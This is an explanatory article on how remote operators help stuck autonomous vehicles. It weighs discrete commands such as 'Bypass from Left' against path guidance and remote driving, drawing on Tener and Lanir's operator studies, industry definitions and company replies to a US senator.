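# Guiding autonomous vehicles remotely with discrete commands: when operators find them adequate

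## How a stuck autonomous vehicle gets help from a person

Remote operation of autonomous vehicles means supporting a driverless car, shuttle or truck from a control room, which may be in another city. The vehicle normally drives itself using an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perceive the road and control steering and speed. Developers design this system for a limited set of conditions (its operational design domain), such as certain streets, fair weather or daylight hours. Even under these conditions, the vehicle sometimes encounters a situation its software cannot handle. Because nobody is at the wheel, a person elsewhere, called the remote operator, has to help.

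Waymo and Zoox, two American robotaxi companies, use systems in which the operator advises the vehicle, which still does the driving. The Berlin company Vay has people drive its cars remotely. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, suspect that many developers prefer advisory systems because they are easier to build, though Hans works for Vay and so has a stake in the comparison. In the simplest form of advice, the operator chooses a high-level decision from a set of discrete commands, such as "continue" or "bypass from the left", and the vehicle does the rest. Specialists disagree about how often such commands are enough.

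### One request from start to finish

A storm might bring down a tree across a driverless taxi's lane on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them.

The taxi first brings itself to a stop. *J3016* (2021), the standard from the engineering society SAE International that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first. A vehicle at Level 4, the grade of automation that needs no human fallback within its operational design domain, must be able to reach this state unaided. Parr, Harvey and colleagues, who charted eight kinds of incident step by step in 2024, see the stop as a way to give the operator time, since someone who joins without warning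 must understand the scene before giving a useful instruction.

Next the taxi sends an assistance request, with the reason if its software has found one. Waymo, in *Fleet response* (2024), compared this call to "phone-a-friend". *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) presents a prototype control screen for such requests and assumes that the vehicle's software will usually identify why the vehicle stopped. This matters because the prototype links each recognised reason to a short menu of suitable commands. If the software can't identify the reason, the operator must work out the problem from the pictures and search the full list of commands.

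At the control centre, software assesses the request by urgency, vehicle type and other features, then places it in a queue. It matches the request to the next free operator with the right skills, since some operators may be better qualified than others to handle buses. Tener and Lanir also suggest that a centre could track how alert its operators are by taking physiological measurements. The chosen operator is notified, connects to the taxi and sees live video and data from other sensors, such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The operator has not seen the road leading up to the obstacle, so the prototype also displays traffic signs from the stretch behind the vehicle and marks the obstacle on the screen.

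The operator sees that the opposite lane is clear and taps "Bypass from Left". The automated driving system plans a path around the tree, watches for oncoming traffic and steers. A command can be advisory. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's operators give advice that the driving system can use or reject. Once the taxi is past the tree and back on its planned route, it resumes normal driving and the connection ends.

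The published evidence for this sequence is thin. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, knew of no earlier description of it, so they asked nine experts with at least a year of remote operation experience to fill in a template. Five described a remote driving session and four a session in which the vehicle keeps driving. All four in the latter group included a notification from the vehicle, and three included a stopping manoeuvre, but most of the other steps came from only one or two people. The return to self-driving was among the less settled parts. One expert wanted the operator to mark in advance the point at which the vehicle resumes driving itself. Otherwise, the operator would have to stop the vehicle and restart it from a standstill.

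### Three methods on one scale

The operator could also have helped the taxi in two other ways. In path guidance, the operator marks points or draws a route around the tree for the vehicle to follow. In remote driving, the operator controls steering and speed continuously, usually with a wheel and pedals, until the vehicle has passed the tree.

| | Discrete command | Path guidance | Remote driving |
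|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to do | The operator, often from options that the vehicle offers | The operator | The operator |
| Who lays out the path | The automated driving system | The operator, in outline or in detail | The operator, while driving |
| Who steers and brakes | The automated driving system | The automated driving system | The operator |
| How often the operator acts | Once per decision | Once per route, with several points or a drawn line | Continuously |
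| At the fallen tree | One tap on "Bypass from Left" | A line drawn around the tree | Steering past the tree by hand |

From left to right, the person does more of the driving and the vehicle does less, and delay in the video and control signals does more harm. A vehicle given a discrete command must be able to find a safe way around the tree, whereas one driven remotely needs little more than working cameras, controls and a connection.

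*Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) divides the scale more finely, by how capable the vehicle has to be. Levels 1 and 2 are both remote driving, but at level 2 software corrects the operator's inputs to avoid collisions. At level 3 the operator helps the vehicle perceive, for instance by classifying an object or reading a hand gesture. At level 4 the operator suggests goals or waypoints, and at level 5 the operator only authorises an option that the vehicle has proposed. A discrete command can fall at either of the top two levels. "Bypass from Left" belongs at level 5 if the taxi has already worked out a route around the tree and needs only approval, but it is closer to level 4 if the operator had to think of the manoeuvre.

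Help with perception does not fit neatly into the three methods. *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, describes a laboratory set-up in which the operator could tap one of three touch-screen buttons to classify an obstacle as free space, a static object or a dynamic object. This is as quick as giving a discrete command, but it changes the vehicle's model of the road, and the software still chooses the manoeuvre. The operator could also guide the vehicle's path on the same screen, by drawing a line with a pen or tapping dots on the road.

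Working systems mix the methods. According to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, Waymo's operators may choose a lane for the vehicle or propose a path for it to consider. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues includes Voyage, a former self-driving start-up whose operators could begin with a simple "Proceed" or a path and drive the vehicle remotely if that wasn't enough. Tener and Lanir likewise put a tablet for commands beside a steering wheel and pedals. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which method should be the default and how often operators will need the others.

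### What the standards call these methods

In J3016, SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving mainly by who performs the "dynamic driving task". This is the real-time work of driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing destinations and waypoints. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information or advice" to a driverless vehicle, so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The automated driving system performs the whole driving task throughout. In remote driving, a remote driver performs part or all of that task in real time and has authority to overrule the system's steering and speed.

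Under these definitions, discrete commands and path guidance both count as remote assistance. In one of the standard's own examples, a person supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. It is less clear whether help with perception counts. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the automated driving system is supposed to perform alone, so under a strict reading an assistant could not label an object for the vehicle. Yet in another of the standard's examples, an assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that a large object in the lane is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The assistant has classified the object, although the vehicle receives only the instruction. Bogdoll and colleagues judged the definition insufficient for the systems they surveyed and widened it to include perception.

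In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, tried to clear up the remaining confusion. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes remote assistance as "guidance, suggestions, or recommendations" from a remote location, without direct control of the vehicle. In remote driving, a person takes control from afar and performs the driving task, or the fallback when the system fails, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. The consortium treats remote driving as safety-critical and remote assistance as not, so the vehicle remains fully responsible for safe operation even while it follows advice, which is harder to defend when the advice is wrong.

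Other authors use the same words differently. BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes help to passengers and other road users in remote assistance. Parr and colleagues reserve the term for such help and call instructions to the vehicle "remote management". According to the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, Aurora calls its service Teleassist, Zoox uses TeleGuidance and Argo AI used Remote Guidance. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that the international regulators' working group had reached no consensus on definitions. A proposed revision would replace that statement with a note that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. Because the label alone may mislead, anyone comparing studies has to look at what the operators did.

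### Why vehicles still ask

Sometimes the automated driving system cannot interpret the scene. In an example from Tener and Lanir, it detects something in the air ahead but cannot tell whether it is a falling rock or a plastic bag. Nick and colleagues list roadworks that change the course of the street, stickers on road signs and poor visibility among the frequent causes. Hans and Walter consider temporary changes to a familiar road, such as a construction site or an accident, the hardest to handle, because developers can hardly predict the forms they will take. They expect systems to handle more of these cases over time. But as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its vehicles kept meeting situations for which they had no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled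 its robotaxis in November 2026 over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of intersections where a person directs the traffic.

In other cases the system interprets the scene well enough but needs permission to break a traffic rule. The taxi at the fallen tree may have found a safe path but stopped because the path crosses a solid line. AutoVision News describes a similar case from the AVSC's best practice, in which temporary lane markings lead a vehicle onto the shoulder, where it may not normally drive, and it requests a person's confirmation before following them. German legislation of 2021 allows a "technical supervisor" to authorise manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes or to supply alternatives. Discrete commands suit requests for permission particularly well, because the vehicle already has a plan and needs only a yes or no.

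A vehicle may also be physically unable to continue. The falling tree might have burst one of the taxi's tyres, in which case the operator could not complete the trip by sending commands, drawing a path or steering remotely. Other causes that Parr and colleagues give are mechanical faults, collision damage and a battery too low to finish the journey. The operator then talks to the passengers, calls a recovery team and arranges another vehicle. Such requests matter little to the choice between the three methods, but they still take up an operator's time.

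A vehicle can get help this way only if it detects that it is in trouble. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help are not necessarily a safety concern. He was concerned about a vehicle that should call but instead "is driving confused without realizing it". Waymo's operators answer requests and do not monitor its vehicles continuously, so a vehicle in that state would get no help from them, no matter how good their commands are.

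### Where the idea came from

The idea of directing a machine by occasional instructions is older than the robotaxi. In a 1989 article, which Bogdoll and colleagues quote at length, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described a person supervising a distant robot. The supervisor occasionally communicates goals, plans, constraints and suggestions, and the robot carries out the task using its own sensors. Sheridan called this supervisory control, as distinct from direct, continuous control by hand. Cheng (1987), *A High-Level Control Language For An Autonomous Land Vehicle*, had already presented an early version for a land vehicle, a command language for the experimental vehicle of FMC, an American manufacturer. It converted a list of map coordinates into directions, path segments and advice on following roads, then combined these with the vehicle's sensor readings to produce movement commands.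 In present terms, that is closer to path guidance than to a discrete command, because the person supplied points.

Commands for whole manoeuvres came from research on cars with a driver on board. In Conduct-by-Wire, a concept from the Technical University of Darmstadt, the driver selected a manoeuvre such as a lane change and the car carried it out. Tener and Lanir cite manoeuvre-based work by Flemisch and by Kauer among the forerunners of their own interface, which moves the person from the driver's seat to a control centre. Unlike a driver on board, who has watched the road for the whole trip and can feel the car brake, a remote operator joins after the vehicle has stopped and must choose a command using only what its sensors send.

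## The case for commands as the normal method

Felix Tener and Joel Lanir, researchers at the University of Haifa, have made the fullest case for handling most assistance requests with commands. They start by pointing out that a remote operator using a wheel and pedals cannot feel the vehicle accelerate or hear the traffic around it, and has to steer by slightly delayed video. Yet most of the working systems they knew of relied on these controls.

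### What commands are supposed to improve

Tener and Lanir (2023), in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, expected commands to shorten each session, because tapping "wait" or "progress slowly" takes far less time than driving past an obstacle. They envisaged large fleets, with several control centres in a region and operators who each handle many stuck vehicles in a shift. At that scale, saving even a little time on each request would matter.

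Tener and Lanir later described the time saving more firmly, without having measured it. In 2023 they wrote that commands had "the potential to significantly shorten" sessions. In 2025 they wrote that commands "markedly" shorten them, and cited their own 2024 study, which had not timed any sessions. Comparing the tap that sends a command with a remote drive also leaves out part of the operator's work. In their 2024 design, the operator assesses the scene, chooses a command, and then watches until the vehicle completes the manoeuvre. A remote driver also has to assess the scene, so an operator who watches the whole manoeuvre may save more effort than time.

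Operators could also use the same commands for cars, shuttles and trucks. A remote driver who switches from a small car to a bus has to adjust to its length, width and braking. The command "bypass from left" means the same thing for both, and each vehicle's software works out the steering. Tener and Lanir argue that operators could then move between fleets without learning how each type handles, though they would still have to judge whether a gap that suits a car also suits a bus.

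Two further arguments for commands are that they take less of the operator's attention and are less affected by delay in the connection. A remote driver on a city street must keep to the lane, control speed and watch for pedestrians all at once, whereas an operator giving a command makes one decision. Delay affects every correction a remote driver makes, because each depends on what the video shows at that moment. After a command, the vehicle makes these corrections itself, using its own sensors. Tener and Lanir's 2025 paper lists "overcoming of the latency barrier" among the advantages. Tener, Lanir and Boker write more cautiously in *You, Me, and the AV* that remote assistance "may alleviate some of these problems".

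A framework from German research institutes and companies, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), divides an operator's work into sensing, planning and acting. Discrete commands remove the difficulties of acting from a distance but do much less to help with sensing. The operator still has to understand an unfamiliar street from video, and a misunderstanding can lead to a bad command as easily as to bad steering.

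Tener and Lanir also expect commands to be safer. They cite a US Department of Transportation figure that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, and report that Waymo's vehicles had 0.41 crashes per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers. They reason that if the automated driving system drives better than a person, it should steer even when a person has to make the decision.

### Which commands operators asked for

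All of this assumes that a suitable command exists when a vehicle gets stuck. For their 2023 paper, Tener and Lanir interviewed 14 experts, who had 20 years' experience on average, about why vehicles would need help. They sorted the reasons into eight groups. Obstacles on the road were mentioned most often (40 times), followed by problems with signs, signals, roadworks and other infrastructure (35) and technical faults (32). Conflicts with rules were mentioned least often (11). The design team then drew up nearly forty commands of its own, including "ignore this sign" and "piggyback this vehicle".

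For their next study, *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2024) asked operators to supply the commands. They recruited 17 people through a research consortium and its contacts. Thirteen had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles remotely, one had operated such a vehicle by joystick for more than three years while keeping it in sight, and three developed remote operation systems in close contact with operators. Seven had gained most of their experience on military vehicles, and six worked for companies that focus on autonomous shuttles and buses.

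The method resembles an elicitation study, in which researchers show participants a situation and ask what input they would use. Such studies usually look for one winning answer per situation, but Tener and Lanir kept several. They interviewed each participant by video call for about 75 minutes and presented ten scenarios:

- a street paved with tiles
- a slow vehicle ahead
- an animal in the road
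- a fallen tree
- confusing lane markings
- a police officer redirecting traffic
- a passenger who feels unwell
- a merge into heavy traffic
- bad visibility
- a flat tyre

Participants watched 30- to 60-second simulations of the first nine scenarios. The researchers described the flat tyre aloud because it was hard to simulate. For each scenario, they asked which high-level commands the participant would use, what the screen should show, and what else the participant could do.

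This design is better suited to finding commands than to testing whether commands are the right method. Tener and Lanir chose the scenarios partly for their potential to "elicit distinct, high-level commands", and they assumed in their first question that the participant would use some. They also merged similar answers, such as "continue" and "go ahead", and dropped any command with fewer than three mentions in a scenario. This keeps each menu short, but it can exclude an unusual idea suggested by the only operator who has met the problem before. The overall list was more inclusive. For example, it contains "reverse", which was mentioned three times across two scenarios.

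Tener and Lanir grouped the commands into six categories. Adding up the counts they give for individual commands produces the totals below.

| Category | Total mentions | Examples, with mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 206 | Contact a third party (39), contact passenger (38), activate hazard lights (24), honk (19) |
| Route control | 167 | Reroute (45), pull over (41), bypass (39), plot alternative route (17) |
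| Movement pace | 104 | Continue (51), progress slowly (19), wait (12), set speed (12) |
| Other autonomy modes | 89 | Take manual control (72), change driving mode (12), run a set routine (5) |
| Operator's view | 20 | Zoom or switch cameras (16), switch views (4) |
| Lane placement | 17 | Snap to the right or left (10), follow the orange or white lane (4), shift within the lane (3) |

Participants most often answered "continue" for the tiled street, where nothing blocked the vehicle. Tener and Lanir expect this command to be useful whenever sensors report an obstacle that isn't there. Participants wanted "pull over" for bad visibility, technical faults and medical emergencies. They would use "reroute" if a police officer closed a road or a sick passenger needed to go to hospital, and most imagined choosing from several routes on a map. For "bypass", they wanted the vehicle to suggest paths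 so that they only had to pick one.

The smaller categories contain more specialised requests. Operators wanted to zoom in on the police officer's gestures, or inspect the ground beside the road before sending a vehicle across it. Where two sets of lane markings overlapped, one operator proposed a button for the orange lines and another for the white. Some suggestions would change the vehicle's behaviour for a while, such as a "cautious driving mode" for the tiled street. Others combined several steps, so that after a flat tyre one command could switch on the hazard lights, notify people nearby and pull over.

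About a third of all mentions fall under communication. Fifteen of the 17 participants considered an audio link to the passenger essential, and 14 also wanted video. Others wanted to report a hazard to the authorities or ask a bystander to move the dog. A remote driver would need these functions too, so they are not a reason to prefer commands over driving. "Plot alternative route" and "point and go", with 21 mentions between them, are forms of path guidance. Discrete driving commands are therefore only part of the list, which describes a whole control station.

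### The most frequent answer was to take over

Participants mentioned "take manual control" 72 times, more than any other entry, even though the researchers had asked for high-level commands. They mentioned "continue" 51 times. If each participant counted at most once per scenario, they mentioned manual control in about 42 percent of 170 possible cases.

The ranking overstates the preference for remote driving because it lists remote driving as a single entry but splits the alternatives into many, including "continue", "progress slowly" and "bypass". Manual control accounts for about one in five of all mentions that concern how the vehicle moves, including its route, pace, lane position and driving mode. Participants could also name several options for the same scenario, and a mention does not show whether they would drive manually first or only after a command had failed. Habit may also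 have played a part, since people used to controlling a machine directly may switch to manual control sooner.

Even so, the result rules out the strong version of the argument, that commands can replace remote driving. Tener and Lanir accept this and conclude that, with current technology, continuous manual control will be needed as a fallback "in many road situations" and that switching from commands to driving has to be easy. They still argue that operators should try commands first in most cases.

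Such a fallback reduces the promised savings. An operator who may have to drive a bus past an obstacle still has to learn how the bus handles, even if commands are the same for every vehicle. The control centre still needs steering wheels, pedals and a connection good enough for remote driving. How much of the savings is lost depends on how often commands fail, which an interview study cannot measure.

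Tener and Lanir later showed seven of the participants a draft interface for three of the scenarios: the fallen tree, the police officer and the merge into heavy traffic. It listed the commands for each scenario in order of how often participants had named them. Most of the seven found the approach practical and the commands sufficient for these scenarios, although five preferred manual control for the merge. One called remote driving "the last resort". But these seven had helped to supply the commands, and they judged screen designs without guiding a moving vehicle.

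### What companies allow their operators to do

A political inquiry made public much of the evidence from company practice. On February 3, 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he was concerned about risks to safety, privacy and national security from remote workers, some of them overseas.

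According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the letter contained 14 questions, and staff followed up for further details. The questions covered whether operators only advise the vehicle or may change its path, and whether they ever drive it remotely. They also covered the frequency of help, delay, location, qualifications, security and any crashes in which an operator's help had played a part. The companies replied between February 17 and March 26. On March 31 the office published the replies with its findings, and Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

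Six of the seven companies do not let remote operators drive the vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares Aurora's operators to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The other companies vary in what they permit operators to do, according to their letters, which the senator's office published in the same file.

| Company | What operators may do | Direct control of the vehicle |
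|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, for example at an unusual road closure | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes, outside its pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | None |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, or nudge the vehicle forwards or backwards | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
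| Waymo | Answer questions, request a lane or propose a path | No remote driving; a 2 mph tool can prompt a stopped vehicle to leave a fast lane |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |

The replies support the idea that the vehicle should keep driving. They support relying on discrete commands alone less strongly, because at least four of the companies also let operators suggest or change a path. May Mobility's approvals come closest to a simple command, since the operator may only have to accept a choice the vehicle has already worked out.

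Both exceptions in the last column are for vehicles stuck in bad places. Tesla permits direct control as a last resort, so that operators can move a vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's tool would move a vehicle a short distance at fixed steering angles, from the lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder. Waymo told the senator in its letter that nobody has used the tool outside training.

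Waymo has given the most detailed account of ordinary requests, describing them in 2024 as a series of questions and answers. At a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, the vehicle may send a question about which lane the cones close. The operator can watch live video from the exterior cameras, rewind it, and see a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected, and might then answer that a lane is closed. Only the most complex cases call for a proposed path.

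The vehicle can reject an operator's answer or delay acting on it. In one example from Waymo's letter, a vehicle waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the vehicle backed up to make space, then rejoined the road when the operator suggested it. Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025. Waymo says the auditors checked whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving, and found that it followed industry best practice.

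Tener and Lanir's participants had in mind something somewhat stronger than an answer that the vehicle can reject. One of them wanted a stop button that works "no matter what". Shi and colleagues describe a proposed third category, remote intervention, in which the operator overrides the driving system without driving, such as by releasing a vehicle to continue its trip or ordering a safe stop. "Continue" and "pull over", two of the most popular commands in the 2024 study, could therefore be either advice or orders, depending on how a company builds its system.

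Waymo's figures give some support to the claim about short sessions. According to its letter, an exchange typically lasts only seconds, the operator then returns to a shared pool, and the vehicle resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. This lets about 70 operators on duty serve some 3,000 vehicles. But the requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle, so the typical duration across all of them reveals little about the hard ones.

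A short exchange also does not guarantee a short delay for the passenger. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that its vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area affected by a power cut at the peak of the outage, which had darkened traffic signals. The measure covers stops in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other vehicles manually.

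All seven companies declined to disclose how often operators help, so outsiders cannot work out how many requests end with a single command. Motional did report that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022, and that the share has since fallen to about 6 percent. It attributes the drop to its vehicles' improved ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. A static obstacle is the standard example of a problem that "bypass" can solve. If other companies have had the same experience, vehicles increasingly handle the easiest cases for commands without help, and the remaining requests may suit commands less well. Because Motional's figures are shares, they do not show whether the number of other requests has grown.

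### Whether a good crash record supports commands

The 94 percent figure describes crashes that happened with people driving. It does not show that an automated driving system would have avoided them, or that it would not cause others. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes concerned a mistake that most human drivers would not make. Commands also do not remove human error, because the operator can be wrong to let the taxi cross the solid line.

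The comparison of crash rates is better evidence, because it measures what automated vehicles did. The comparison that Tener and Lanir cite covered only 7.1 million driverless miles, according to Waymo's list of its safety publications (2024), so a rate of 0.41 per million miles corresponds to about three crashes. Waymo later reported, in its letter to Markey, 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles.

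Even the longer record mostly measures ordinary driving, whereas operators help in situations the vehicle finds difficult. If a fleet drove one mile in every thousand under an operator's command, and crashed a hundred times as often on those miles as on the rest, its overall crash rate would rise by only about 10 percent. A fleet with Waymo's record would still look much safer than human drivers. The human figure has a similar weakness, because it describes people driving at normal speeds from inside their own cars, while a remote driver might only creep past a fallen tree.

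Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, so any help its vehicles received over those miles was remote assistance. A fleet that relies on advice can evidently keep serious crashes rare overall. Determining whether the same vehicles would have done better or worse with a remote driver in difficult moments would require comparing both methods in the same situations.

Tener and Lanir acknowledge this gap. They list as a limitation of their 2024 study that an advantage of commands over remote driving in certain scenarios "is yet to be proven". They call for a comparison of the two methods on operators' performance, mental load, safety and situation awareness (their grasp of what is around the vehicle and what will happen next). They had already planned such a comparison in 2023, but in their 2025 paper they instead tested the usability of a command interface with 14 experienced operators.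 They still describe commands there as "likely faster and safer than remote driving", citing the 2024 study and the source of the 94 percent figure.

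## The view that commands are enough only in some situations

In a usability study that Tener and Lanir reported in 2025, people who know the work responded to a full set of commands. Nearly all of them liked the idea but named places where they would not use it. Their reservations are more useful than their general approval because most concern a particular command on a particular road.

### Fourteen experts and a clickable prototype

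Tener and Lanir built a prototype of 175 screens covering three scenarios: police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic, and a static obstacle (a fallen tree). They simulated each scenario as a clip of 30 to 60 seconds, took screenshots, and linked them so that each command led to pictures of the vehicle carrying it out. Some commands opened a short dialogue. For example, after choosing "Reroute", the operator could look for another route, confirm or cancel.

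Of the 14 participants, 12 had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles remotely, and two had developed such systems alongside operators. At least eight had learned the work in the army, some of them on border patrol vehicles, whereas the prototype was meant for robotaxis and shuttles in cities. The sessions took place over Zoom and lasted 90 minutes on average. Participants first explored the screens while thinking aloud, then resolved each scenario twice, using different commands the second time. For example, someone who had used "Bypass from Left" to get the vehicle past the tree had to find another way to do so. This made people try commands they would not otherwise have chosen, which revealed several weaknesses.

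All but one participant called guiding a vehicle with discrete commands realistic and desirable. One argued that it prevents human error and spares the operator the difficult task of driving remotely. Another thought that today's vehicles sense enough of their surroundings to share the work. Four of those in favour added that it depends on the situation. The one dissenter thought commands could work only where every vehicle is autonomous. Tener and Lanir do not give her reasons, but in that case there would be no human drivers, whose moves are hard to predict.

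The participants also filled in two questionnaires. The first measured usability on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 is best. Tener and Lanir compared the results with benchmark values from 21 studies of other systems.

| | Prototype | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.775 | 2.82 |
| Usefulness of the system | 2.357 | 2.80 |
| Quality of information | 3.464 | 3.02 |
| Quality of the interface | 2.714 | 2.49 |

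Overall, the prototype was about as usable as the average system. The standard deviation was 1.175 across 14 people, so the standard error is roughly 0.31, about seven times the gap between the overall score and the benchmark. The prototype scored better than the benchmark on usefulness and worse on information and interface, but none of these gaps reaches two standard errors either. On the second questionnaire, which measures acceptance from -2 to 2, the prototype scored 0.885 for usefulness and 1.053 for satisfaction, both about halfway between neutral and the maximum.

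These scores reflect the screens more than the commands. Eleven participants did not understand that a red layer in front of the vehicle meant it had stopped, and eleven mistook the microphone icon for a mute button. Such faults can lower a score even if every command is right. No one rated a steering wheel on the same scales, so the scores are no basis for comparing the two methods.

Participants saw still screens and no live vehicle. This matters most for the scenarios with traffic, because they could not estimate how fast other vehicles were moving, which is the first thing an operator needs to know before a merge. Error handling was mostly missing, so they saw little of what happens when a command fails. They also had no training on the system, and Tener and Lanir note that training might resolve some of the complaints without changing the design.

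The view on the screen may also have been better than a real operator would get. It showed the vehicle and its surroundings from behind and above, which all the participants found helpful. But one participant, the founder of a remote operation company, objected that real sensors could not produce this view, because lidar has a limited range and objects block its beams. An operator relying on ordinary camera images might feel less sure about choosing "Bypass from Left".

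A later version of the study, in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*, uses the same group of participants, and its abstract still describes three scenarios and 14 people. Tener and Lanir now write "remote assistance" instead of "tele-assistance", and mention "complete interactive cycles" where the preprint counted screens. They also changed "expert teleoperators" to "domain experts", which better describes a group that included two developers.

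### Commands that did not fit the scene

The most specific objections come from the follow-up in *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, in which seven operators reviewed draft screens for the same three scenarios and objected to four commands.

Five of the seven were reluctant to use "continue" at the fallen tree. One accepted that the command could be available but did not want it as the default, since driving over the obstacle might not be a good idea. The command can become appropriate later if somebody removes the tree, which is one of the uses Tener and Lanir had in mind for it. Most of the participants thought "continue" was too risky in heavy traffic.

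"U-turn" failed for a different reason. The tree in this study lay across a one-way road with unpaved ground on both sides, and three participants pointed out that a vehicle could not sensibly turn round there, because it would then be facing the wrong way and might have got stuck in the mud. Four people also rejected the command for the merge, because turning round would not get the vehicle through the junction. In the 2025 study, one participant objected to "Reroute" on similar grounds, arguing that a vehicle can meet heavy traffic anywhere, so a system that deals with it by changing route is badly designed.

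"Gap keep" tells the vehicle to follow another at a set distance. In the merge scenario, one participant noticed that the car ahead was already inside the junction, so there was nothing useful to follow. Another expected the leading car to drive off while the operator was still giving the command. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 40 metres in the five seconds an operator might need to select it and set a distance. A participant in the 2025 study asked what the vehicle should do if it reached a stop sign while keeping the gap.

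"Progress slowly" caused the most discussion because nobody was certain what it meant. The vehicle might roll until the operator stopped it, or move a fixed distance and stop by itself. One participant proposed defining it as a move of half a metre. At that distance, crossing a ten-metre junction would take 20 commands, and the operator would in effect be driving with buttons, which the same participant said was not the aim. Others suggested two separate commands, "slide" and "inch forward", or a button that moves the vehicle only while the operator holds it down.

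A participant in the 2025 study explained how "progress slowly" differs from the other commands. An operator who chooses "Bypass from Left" makes a decision and hands over a whole manoeuvre, whereas one who chooses "progress slowly" expects an immediate response and will probably want to repeat the command a moment later. Tener and Lanir concluded that an interface should treat the two kinds of command differently. The distinction also suggests that commands may be inadequate when an operator has to repeat one every few seconds, because the operator has then gone back to continuous control with worse controls than a wheel and pedals.

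### A weaker feeling of control

A few of the seven said that commands made them feel less in control than driving did, and one of the 14 in the 2025 study said the same. This was partly because of what they could see. Participants wanted to turn the cameras themselves, look behind the vehicle before a U-turn, keep a map in view and know how a new route would change the arrival time. Better screens could meet all of these wishes without adding a steering wheel.

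The method itself also limits when commands are enough. For *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues held a workshop at the Technical University of Munich in which eight experts compared six methods of remote operation. Two come close to discrete commands. In "collaborative planning", the vehicle suggests paths and the operator picks one. In "perception modification", the operator corrects what the vehicle has detected, for instance by marking an obstacle as false. These two came fifth and sixth for controllability, meaning how well the operator can judge a critical situation, choose a response and carry it out. The experts said that an operator generally cannot change a decision after the vehicle receives it. Both methods ranked in the top three on the other four measures, which were completion time, the risk from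 human mistakes, robustness to a bad network and mental demand.

Feeling in control is therefore a poor test, by itself, of whether commands are adequate. An operator may feel uneasy while a vehicle safely drives around a tree, or comfortable steering remotely while the video lags. But the complaint does identify a real limit, because commands work badly when the operator is likely to need to change the decision halfway through.

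The objections from the 2024 and 2025 papers should count as one body of evidence. The remark about whether "progress slowly" means sliding or moving a fixed distance appears in both almost word for word, though the 2024 paper attributes it to participant 13 and the 2025 paper to participant 6. Both papers quote someone who wants to be able to swerve if a motorcycle enters the junction. So the two evaluations probably share participants and may draw on some of the same interviews. In each paper, four people reject the U-turn in heavy traffic, and they could be the same four.

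### Four conditions

Taken together, the cases suggest that a discrete command is adequate when four things hold:

- The scene is nearly static.
- The vehicle can still perceive the road and steer.
- The vocabulary contains the act that the situation needs.
- The vehicle or the operator knows the reason for the request.

A scene can be "nearly static" even if other road users are moving, as long as the operator's decision stays right. "Bypass from left" remains a good decision while a cyclist goes by, because the vehicle can wait for the cyclist and then set off. At a busy junction, "go now" may be right for only a second or two. "Gap keep" did not meet this condition, because the decision was out of date before the operator had finished making it. After their workshop, Brecht and colleagues similarly recommended remote driving where the problem changes during the session, such as when the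 vehicle must pass oncoming traffic, and where the solution has to be negotiated with other road users.

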